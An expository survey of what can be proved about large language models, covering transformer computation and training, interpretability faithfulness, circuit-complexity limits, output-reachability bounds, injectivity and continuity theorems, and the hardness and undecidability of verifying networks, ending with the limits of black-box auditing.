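# What Can and Cannot Be Proved About Large Language Models and Their Training Data

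## What a theorem about a language model has to say

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are usually billions of numbers that an automatic training procedure sets by processing a very large collection of text. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model on any input and see every intermediate number. But mathematicians and computer scientists have proved very little about how such models behave, and most of what people know about them comes from experiments.

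A proof covers every input in the set it names, including any that no experiment has tried. This matters for safety because a harmful answer may be improbable, and *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, points out that testers who sample a model's answers seldom see such answers. But a proof needs a precise statement to prove, and such statements are hard to formulate for a language model.

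### What the model computes

A model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a syllable or a short word. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can handle. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens, and *Modular TTT* (2026) still trains new models with this vocabulary. Newer vocabularies are often larger. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one of 200,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

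Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2). The vectors for all positions in the text form the residual stream, and each layer of the network changes the stream only by adding something to it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write one layer as two additions, with $H$ for the stream as it enters:

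$$H' = H + \mathrm{Attn}(H), \qquad H_{\text{next}} = H' + \mathrm{MLP}(H').$$

The first addition, attention, moves information between positions. In the form that Peyré (2025), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives, position $p$ receives a weighted average of vectors from itself and the positions before it:

$$\sum_{q \le p} M_{p,q}\, V x_q, \qquad M_{p,q} = \frac{e^{\langle Qx_p,\,Kx_q\rangle}}{\sum_{r \le p} e^{\langle Qx_p,\,Kx_r\rangle}}.$$

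Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The second formula exponentiates each score in a list and divides by the total, an operation called softmax. The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, one more matrix and one more softmax turn the final vector into next-token probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. Real models also rescale the vectors along the way and run several attention operations in parallel, but these steps involve no more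 complicated arithmetic.

### How training sets the weights

Training needs a score to improve. The usual one, the loss, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8; a model that always put probability one half on the right token would have a loss of 0.69. The right answers come free with the text, since the target is the same text "shifted-by-one", in the phrase of *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025). Gradient descent then changes all the weights $\theta$ a little, in the direction that lowers the loss $L$ fastest, and repeats:

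$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random part of the text.

Although the training rule fits on one line, *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) notes that an exact formula for even one weight matrix after a number of steps is hard to derive, and uses an approximation instead. Peyré explains that when a model's output depends linearly on its weights, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global minimum) and a full theory of convergence exists. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and the theory of its convergence is still largely unresolved.

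The corpus is the training text itself. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its model family of the same name. The first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 9 trillion. The second used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the third used 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. In post-training, the model then learned from example answers, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from rewards. A theorem about next-token prediction on a fixed corpus therefore describes at most the early part of a chatbot's training.

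### Complexity and secrecy

Simon, Kunin and colleagues want to build a physics-like theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics". In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), they stress that an experimenter can record every weight, activation (an intermediate value inside the network), gradient and loss value. In their view the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", because the parts are simple but there are very many of them and they interact nonlinearly. Fully open models support this view. Ettinger and colleagues released the data and code for Olmo 3, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Ai2 announced five more open models, of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026. Nobody has a theory that predicts in detail what even these models will do.

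Outsiders also face secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness, and the mean score was 41. Six developers, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, and companies generally disclosed little about training data. An outside mathematician cannot prove anything specific about weights that only the company holds. Publishing the weights would remove that barrier, but the mathematical difficulty would remain.

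Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a trained network runs from its weights and activations. This is difficult partly because a single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a replacement network, that imitates part of the model but has many more neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. Two types are sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the residual stream, and transcoders, which reproduce the output of an MLP. Each neuron in the replacement network, called a "feature", gets a label summarising the inputs that activate it, and researchers read the labels as an account of the model.

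That account is accurate only to the extent that the replacement network imitates the model. Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, in the worst layer, only 27% of the features on either list were on both. Part of this difference may reflect a real change in the model, since its next-token prediction also changed for 21% of these paraphrases. Either way, a proof about a replacement network applies to the model only if someone also proves a limit on how much the two can differ.

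### The parts of a theorem

A theorem about language models has to specify whether it covers every transformer of a certain kind, a training procedure, or one finished set of weights. A result about one of these does not necessarily hold for another. For example, a proof that some transformer can add long numbers does not show that training will find it, and a proof about one set of weights no longer applies once the developer updates them.

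A theorem also has to state its assumptions, which often don't match real systems. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), mention that theorists sometimes replace softmax with "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score, or on the first of them if there is a tie. For the scores 3, 7, 4 and 7, this gives weights of 0, 1, 0 and 0, whereas softmax would give each of the two sevens about 48%. A theorem about hard attention may still be informative, but applying it to a network with softmax requires a separate argument.

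Proving that a language model has a property requires a precise mathematical statement of that property, called a specification. Bollig lists several for small networks. The simplest requires a network with two inputs to output the larger one. A robustness specification requires the network to put $x$ and $x'$ in the same class whenever $x$ is in a given set and $x'$ is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A fairness specification requires the same decision for any two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender.

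Bollig gives a network that computes the maximum of two numbers exactly. Its three hidden neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$, and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. The second minus the third is $x_2$, so the output is $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + x_2$, which equals $\max(x_1, x_2)$. This algebra proves that the network is correct for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

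Bollig compares it with a network of the same shape but less tidy weights, such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. This second network outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. For 100 and 0 it outputs 107.9, so a tester who tried only the first three pairs might wrongly conclude that it computes the maximum to within a few tenths.

This small network also shows how the answer depends on the kind of claim. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 100. A worst-case claim covers every input in the stated set, and the largest error here is 7.9, at the pair just mentioned. An average-case claim concerns the expected result when inputs are drawn at random. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is about 0.42. A high-probability claim allows exceptions but limits how often they occur. Here, the error is below 1 for about 97% of pairs. All three claims are true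 of the same weights, but the average-case claim is a poor guide for someone who cares about rare failures.

The worst-case figure of 7.9 is a bound, a number that a quantity provably does not exceed (or, for a lower bound, does not fall below). "At most 10" would also be a correct bound, only looser. A bound is vacuous if it is true but so loose that it adds nothing to what was already known. An example is a proof that a model's accuracy is at least 0%. Many bounds for large networks are vacuous, so the number in a theorem matters as much as the fact that the theorem exists.

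Testing gives only a lower bound on the worst error, no matter how many inputs one tries. Trying the pair 3 and 2 shows that the worst error is at least 0.049, and trying 100 and 0 raises that to 7.9. An upper bound requires a sound method, which never certifies a false property but may fail to certify a true one. Ladner and Althoff measured the gap between GPT-2 and its replacement networks in both ways. They searched for inputs with a large gap, and they ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove a stated property of a given network or find a counterexample. The largest gap found and the verifier's upper bound both grew in the later layers, which is good evidence that the replacements do get worse there and that the increase isn't just due to loose bounds from the verifier.

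Rigorous results about full-size language models are usually narrow. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives rigorous bounds on the probability that a given model produces harmful output, and its method scales to state-of-the-art models. But the bounds hold for one fixed prompt, so a reworded request needs a new calculation. *BEAVER* has a different limit, a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Verification up to that tolerance settles every output sequence with a probability above $\varepsilon$ but may leave rarer ones unresolved.

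### Four obstacles

People want to know whether a model is truthful or harmless, but nobody can write a formal specification of either property. Bollig illustrates this with a classifier of animal pictures, noting that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Robustness and fairness are easier to define, but they are only substitutes for truthfulness and harmlessness, and a network that gives the same wrong answer to every input satisfies both definitions. Software that translates English rules into logic does not yet solve the problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, and a proof based on a mistranslated rule would give false assurance.

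**Too many inputs to enumerate.** With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different prompts of just ten tokens is

$$50{,}000^{10} = (5 \times 10^4)^{10} \approx 10^{47}.$$

A machine that checked a billion billion prompts per second would need about 200 billion times the age of the universe to finish. A 200,000-token vocabulary multiplies the number of prompts by another million, and Olmo 3 accepts inputs of some 65,000 tokens. The number of possible outputs grows in the same way. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) calls a direct model of all the text a language model might generate possible in theory but highly inefficient. These counts rule out checking cases one at a time, but proof may still be possible, since the algebra for the maximum network covered infinitely many cases at once.

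**Learned weights with no designed structure.** That algebra was short because a person had chosen the weights so that terms would cancel. Gradient descent doesn't optimize for such cancellation, and without it a proof may have to check each combination of active and inactive ReLU neurons separately. Three neurons allow at most eight combinations, but a hundred allow up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and language models have far more than a hundred. If interpretability researchers could recover the algorithm that a network runs, a proof could follow the algorithm's steps instead. This is one reason why the faithfulness of replacement networks matters so much.

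**The distribution of text inputs is unknown.** The average error of 0.42 depended on all pairs of inputs being equally likely. If the second input were always 0, the same network's average error would be about 4. Nobody has a formula for how likely different text inputs are. Simon and colleagues describe training data as samples from an unknown distribution and add that nobody has yet found a simple way to characterise real data. Even a large corpus is a finite sample, and the prompts that users type later may come from a different distribution, especially when some users are looking for failures. Worst-case claims need no probabilities, but they have to hold for all $10^{47}$ prompts, including gibberish that no one will ever type.

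## Theorems about what transformers can compute

A theorem can avoid the difficulty of analyzing a model's billions of learned weights by holding for any values of those weights. Such a theorem covers every model of a given design, including those not yet trained, and applying it doesn't require access to a company's files. The best-known results of this kind compare transformers with Boolean circuits.

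### Transformers as shallow circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns a string of bits into an answer. It is different from the "circuits" that interpretability researchers look for inside trained networks. A Boolean circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so complexity theorists study families with one circuit for each length $n$.

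TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$, can solve with polynomially many gates (at most $n^k$ for some fixed $k$) and a depth that doesn't grow with $n$. The gates are threshold gates, which count the 1s among their inputs and compare the count with a fixed number. For example, an "at most three" gate outputs 0 for the input 110011, which contains four 1s.

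Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers falls inside TC0 if its numerical precision is limited. They assume that the model's state at each position, and every intermediate result, fits into $c \log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens and $c$ is a constant. That many bits can take only $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ different values. A circuit can therefore hold a complete lookup table for any function of them, with polynomially many gates and a depth of 3. The proof then builds a circuit that imitates the transformer:

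1. A table turns each token and its position into a starting vector (depth 3).
2. For each pair of positions, a table computes the attention weight before softmax divides by the total (depth 3). All these tables work in parallel.
3. An adding circuit sums the $n$ weights to give that total. Call its depth $D$.
4. More tables divide each weight by the total and multiply the result by the vector it belongs to (depth 3).
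5. The adding circuit sums these $n$ products (depth $D$).
6. A last table does the rest of the layer, including the MLP (depth 3).

Steps 2 to 6 make up one layer, so a transformer with $L$ layers needs a circuit of depth $3 + L(9 + 2D)$. Threshold gates can add $n$ numbers at a constant depth, so neither $D$ nor the total depth depends on $n$. Transformers with hard attention don't need to add $n$ numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal recount that these transformers fall into a weaker class, AC0, whose circuits cannot decide whether most of $n$ bits are 1.

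Limited precision is a mild assumption because real models use numbers of a fixed size, such as 16 bits, which is more restrictive for long inputs than letting the size grow with $\log n$. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice, so rounding does not explain the limit. The limit arises because transformers process all positions at once, which also makes them fast to train.

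The circuit in the proof is too large to build. The smallest GPT-2 stores 768 numbers per position, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, and a table for every possible state would need about $2^{12{,}288}$ gates. This counts as polynomial only because the size of the state stays fixed as $n$ grows. The theorem describes how the computation scales with length, and Merrill and Sabharwal stress that it does not rule out a real transformer solving hard problems when $n$ is small.

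### Composing permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement, such as "swap the first two objects" or "move the first object to the end". Applying these two in that order turns ABCDE into BACDE and then ACDEB. In the opposite order they give BCDEA and then CBDEA, so order matters. The task is to read a long list of permutations of five objects and output the final arrangement.

The obvious method applies them one at a time, which takes $n$ steps. A faster method combines neighbours in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a list of 1,024. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of $n$, which puts the task in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of polynomially many two-input gates can solve at logarithmic depth.

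NC1 contains TC0. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that a very shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into the problem of composing a list of permutations of five objects. If a transformer of fixed depth could compose such lists at every length in a single pass, TC0 would contain everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe they are not equal. If they are right, no choice of weights lets the transformer compose these lists correctly at every length.

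This limit need not matter at the lengths people use. A transformer can spend one layer on each round of pairing. Suppose it stores each permutation as a $5 \times 5$ table of 0s and 1s. Attention fetches the neighbour's table, and the MLP combines tables $A$ and $B$ with the formula

$$(AB)_{ik} = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}(A_{ij} + B_{jk} - 1),$$

which takes 125 neurons. Ten layers are then enough for 1,024 permutations. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers and accepts 1,024 tokens, so if each permutation is one token, a network of that depth could in principle handle every list that fits into its input. This shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

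### An assumption that is still unproved

The impossibility result assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different, which nobody appears to have proved. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), which makes the same assumption for its own hardness result, calls the separation a fundamental open problem. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) notes that strong lower bounds are unknown even for threshold circuits of depth three.

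AI systems have since solved several famous problems in complexity theory. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, lists among the highlights a proof of the unique games conjecture and a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. As Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), this means that no polynomial-size algebraic circuit computes the permanent, which has the same terms as the determinant but all with plus signs.

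None of these results separates TC0 from NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal list the permanent among the problems that, under a similar unproved assumption, a limited-precision transformer cannot solve exactly at all sizes. The new theorem does not remove that assumption, because it applies to algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply, whereas Boolean circuits can manipulate the individual bits of a number.

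That year, AI systems at both companies also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. As a result, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. The refutation is a reason for caution about other unproved beliefs. It is still very plausible that TC0 and NC1 differ, but this is unproved, so results of the form "impossible unless TC0 = NC1" remain conditional.

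### Writing out intermediate steps

The TC0 theorem covers a single pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their setup does not include models that read their own earlier output. A chatbot does this when it reasons in writing.

In the permutation task, the model can write down the arrangement after each permutation. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next permutation in the list, and a shallow network can combine the two. A list of 1,024 permutations then takes 1,024 sequential steps. The number of steps can therefore grow with the input without making the network deeper.

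How much writing out intermediate steps helps in theory depends on the number of steps allowed. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) observes that a constant number of written steps does not overcome limits that hold for every fixed depth, because a deeper network could simulate each step with extra layers. When the number of steps may grow without limit, earlier theorems show that transformers can be Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any algorithm given enough time and memory. But none of these proofs covers softmax attention with bounded positional encodings (the numbers that tell a model each token's position), which is what most current models use. The paper describes the computational power of that combination as an open question.

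A model that can carry out an algorithm may still not do so reliably. If a trained model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 1,024-step algorithm correctly only about 36% of the time. A model with access to tools could instead write a few lines of code and run them. A theorem about one pass through the transformer puts no useful limit on what the transformer and the computer running its code can compute together.

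### How many outputs a prompt can reach

Some limits follow from counting alone and need no unproved assumption. In greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt has exactly one continuation and there cannot be more outputs than prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many eleven-token sequences as ten-token sequences, so ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,000 of the eleven-token sequences.

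Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proved a similar limit for soft prompts. These are vectors that an experimenter feeds directly into the model. They don't have to correspond to any token, so each can carry much more information than a token does. The proof assumes that the $d$ numbers in each vector lie within a distance $r$ of zero, and that the model cannot tell apart values in the same interval of width $\varepsilon$. A prompt of $m$ vectors can then reach at most

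$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

outputs. There are $|V|^n$ sequences of $n$ tokens, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, so some of them are out of reach once

$$n > m \cdot \frac{d \ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}.$$

Beyond that length, the bound on the reachable share shrinks by a factor of $|V|$ with each additional token. For a model with $d = 768$, GPT-2's vocabulary and $1 + 2r/\varepsilon = 1000$, the limit would be about 490 tokens per vector. Random sampling may still produce a sequence that greedy decoding cannot reach, but with a probability of at most 50%.

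To test the formula, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of models from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, with 160 million to 3 billion weights. They used gradient descent to search for soft prompts that made a model reproduce a given text exactly. In the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the search nearly always succeeded for texts up to a certain length, beyond which the success rate dropped sharply. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to $m$ for one to five vectors.

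The theory therefore predicted the shape of the relationship correctly, but its numerical limits were loose. For passages from books, the formula allowed 7.8 to 20.4 times the length per vector that the experiments reached in seven models. With better estimates of the region that real vectors occupy, and of how much of it belongs to each token, the ratio fell to between 4.6 and 10.8. Part of the remaining gap may be due to the search, which can fail to find a soft prompt that exists. The formula's values for these models are also not fully proved, because the researchers estimated the occupied region from 10,000 sample prompts.

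Meyer and colleagues also proved a limit for prompts of any length, under a stronger assumption, roughly that the model cannot distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same distribution. The critical length now grows exponentially with $d$. For $d = 768$ it exceeds $10^{200}$ tokens even if $1 + 4r/\varepsilon$ is only 2, so the bound does not constrain models in practice. To illustrate the limit, they trained models to copy random strings of length up to 50 and then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy fell abruptly at a length that differed between models. A limit of $10^{200}$ tokens cannot explain this drop, which is more likely due to the short training examples.

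### Distinct prompts and distinct states

That counting argument depends on limited precision. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with exact real numbers, a transformer almost never maps two prompts to the same final-layer vector at the last token.

For two different prompts, let $g(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their states in a model with weights $\theta$. Every operation in the network is analytic, meaning that near every point a power series describes it exactly, so $g$ is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $w^2 - w$ is zero at only two points on the line. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making an attention head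 attend to the first token where the prompts differ.

The probability that randomly chosen initial weights give two different prompts the same state is therefore zero. Training does not change this, because a gradient step is an analytic map and cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. Only finitely many prompts fit into the model's input, so the conclusion holds for all pairs at once.

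The theorem requires a finite number of training steps, step sizes between 0 and 1, and an analytic activation function in the MLP. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, is analytic, but ReLU is not, because its graph has a kink at zero. Someone can still build exceptions on purpose, even though they have probability zero. For instance, if two tokens have identical starting vectors, swapping one for the other changes nothing.

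A more serious gap is that computers don't store exact real numbers. GPT-2 has about $10^{4814}$ possible prompts of 1,024 tokens. At 16 bits per number, its final vector has only about $10^{3699}$ possible values, so a vast number of prompts must produce the same vector as another prompt. The theorem therefore holds for the idealised model but not for the program that runs at that precision.

Such collisions seem hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code in six models, and no pair shared the same state. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token and compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of two models, again finding no collisions. They also found none in versions of several models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, which the theorem doesn't cover. For ordinary text,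 these experiments support the practical conclusion better than the theorem does.

The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers a prompt from a model's internal states. It needs the weights and the state at every position in one layer. Starting from the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state, then moves to the next position. It correctly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from the smallest GPT-2, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. A company that stores these states is therefore in effect storing its users' text.

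### Small changes in long prompts

Two different states can lead to nearly the same prediction. Pasten and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) proved that this must happen when two long prompts differ in a small enough share of their tokens. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$, independent of prompt length, such that if two prompts of equal length have the same last token and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their positions, their next-token probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$. They call this property continuity.

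This holds because attention computes an average. If positional encodings are bounded, as in the widely used rotary method, the attention weights before normalisation lie between a minimum $w_{\min}$ and a maximum $w_{\max}$. The changed tokens can then account for at most a share $\delta\, w_{\max}/w_{\min}$ of the average. The hard part of the proof is bounding the effect of early tokens, which strongly influence the positions just after them.

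Continuity limits which patterns one model can learn. Suppose one sequence is all zeros, and another has 1s only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that its share of 1s tends to zero. A model that confidently predicts 0 throughout the first sequence must eventually predict 0 at every position in the second, so it misses infinitely many 1s. Pasten and colleagues call this isolation. It also implies that no single transformer of this kind can learn every periodic sequence, since a pattern with a single 1 in every $k$ symbols is very close to all zeros when $k$ is large. A model can avoid these limits only if its margin of confidence shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

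The theorem gives no value for $\delta$, and computing one for a particular model would be a kind of verification problem that is hard in general. The value could be extremely small. If attention scores can differ by 20, the attention weights can differ by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so one changed token could outweigh all the others in a prompt of 65,000 tokens.

Experiments can show whether real models are insensitive to small changes, but not whether continuity is the cause. When Pasten and colleagues changed one symbol in a string of 190 zeros, none of the models they tested changed its prediction of another zero. This is weak evidence, since zero is the sensible guess either way. A more informative test used 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with a syntax error, which differed by one token. The models had to say whether the code would compile.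 Llama-3-8B-Instruct reacted to the difference in 21% of cases, and phi-4 gave the same answer every time. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family were more sensitive than smaller ones. These failures fit the theorem, but they could also mean that the models were poor at checking code.

Designers can also avoid the theorem's assumptions. One variant of attention multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the text's length, so attention can stay focused on a few tokens as the text grows. The weights are no longer bounded, so the proof does not apply. When Pasten and colleagues made this change, the models became markedly more sensitive to altered symbols.

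## Why no general method can check or explain every network

Theorems that hold for any weights cannot distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one with the same design. Telling them apart requires analysing their particular weights, ideally with a program that takes any network and any specification and returns either a proof or a counterexample. Bollig shows that such a program exists for ReLU networks without attention, if the specification combines linear inequalities using "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The program translates the network and the specification into a single logical formula, which a known algorithm can decide. But the program may take too long to be useful, and for some idealised transformers no such program can exist.

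### Logic puzzles inside a ReLU network

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size (polynomial time). NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and an efficient algorithm can translate every other problem in NP into it. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

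The standard example is satisfiability. A formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper that introduced a verifier for ReLU networks, translated such formulas into networks. With 1 for true and 0 for false,

$$a \text{ or } b \text{ or } c \;=\; 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c).$$

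If all three variables are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause has the value 0. If at least one variable is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause has the value 1. The network computes "not a" as $1 - a$. Its output is the sum of the clause values.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, work through an example with three clauses:

$$(x_0 \text{ or } x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_0 \text{ or } x_1 \text{ or not } x_2) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or } x_2 \text{ or } x_3).$$

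If only $x_1$ is true, the third clause fails and the network outputs 2. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true, it outputs 3. The output can therefore reach 3 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The number of possible assignments grows from 16 with four variables to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ with 300.

A verifier that could efficiently answer such questions for every network could also solve satisfiability efficiently. An input that violates a specification is easy to check once someone has found it, but a safety proof must show that no such input exists, and there may be no short proof of that.

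The construction so far assumes that every input is 0 or 1, whereas a real network accepts any number. Katz and colleagues added neurons that were supposed to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these neurons allow everything in between. If every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so each clause counts as true and even an unsatisfiable formula reaches the maximum. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by requiring

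$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12 = 0,$$

which holds only for $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that a suitable input always has a reasonable number of digits. The repaired proof instead uses a list of which ReLU neurons are active. Once this list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time or show that none exists for that list. Trying every list is also an efficient algorithm for networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons, because there are few lists.

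Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard if the only weights allowed are zero, one fixed negative number and one fixed positive number. However, NP-hardness alone doesn't prove that the running time must be exponential.

### Transformers that read texts of any length

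A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance correctly, even with unlimited time. In *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that accept or reject texts. They proved that it is undecidable whether a given transformer of an idealised kind accepts at least one text. Many verification tasks include this question. For example, proving that a transformer accepts only texts with a certain keyword means proving that it accepts no text without that keyword.

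The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tile types and rules about which types may lie beside or below which others. The tiles must form a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, and the puzzle specifies the first and last tiles. No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether a triangle of some size obeys them.

Sälzer and colleagues write the triangle as a text, row by row, with one token per tile. A tile's right-hand neighbour is the next token, and for a tile in row $r$, the tile below is $r$ tokens later. Attention can find both positions and check the rules. The resulting four-layer transformer accepts exactly the texts that describe a correct triangle. An algorithm that could determine whether this transformer accepts any text would therefore solve the puzzle.

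This transformer uses hard attention, position numbers that grow without limit, and a small ReLU network inside the attention scores. The question remains undecidable even when the transformer's precision is limited to roughly $\log n$ bits for a text of $n$ tokens. Undecidability does not seem to depend on these idealisations, since *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a proof that verification is also undecidable for softmax attention with finite but unbounded precision. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) gives a proof that the corresponding question is undecidable in general for state space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text.

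These proofs need texts of unlimited length. A deployed model accepts a limited number of tokens, so a program could in principle try every prompt, and Sälzer and colleagues confirm that a length limit makes the question decidable. They also studied transformers that store numbers in a fixed number of bits, as computers do. If the position encodings are periodic, the question is decidable and lies in NEXPTIME, where certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. With more general position encodings, it is NEXPTIME-hard. This is a stronger result than NP-hardness because NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, while the same claim about NP-hard problems rests on an unproved conjecture.

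Comparing two models can be even harder. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, deciding whether two transformers with hard attention accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is one of the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory.

### Testing a model from outside

Customers and outside auditors often cannot see a model's weights and can only send it prompts. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state that, in the worst case, any sound verifier with only this "black-box" access needs a number of queries proportional to the number of permitted inputs. For ten-token prompts, that is about $10^{47}$ queries.

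The paper doesn't prove this, but the proof is short. Suppose a verifier certifies a model after trying every prompt except one. Another model could give the same answers to those prompts and a forbidden answer to the remaining one. The verifier would receive the same responses and certify that model too, so it would not be sound.

A single neuron can create such an exception. For $n$ inputs that are each 0 or 1, the neuron

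$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n - n + 1)$$

outputs 1 if every input is 1 and outputs 0 in all other cases. With 100 inputs, a tester would have to try up to $2^{100}$ combinations to be sure of activating it. Someone who can read the weights of this small network can find the right combination immediately. The lower bound is therefore an argument for giving auditors access to the weights, although in a large network such a neuron would be much harder to spot.

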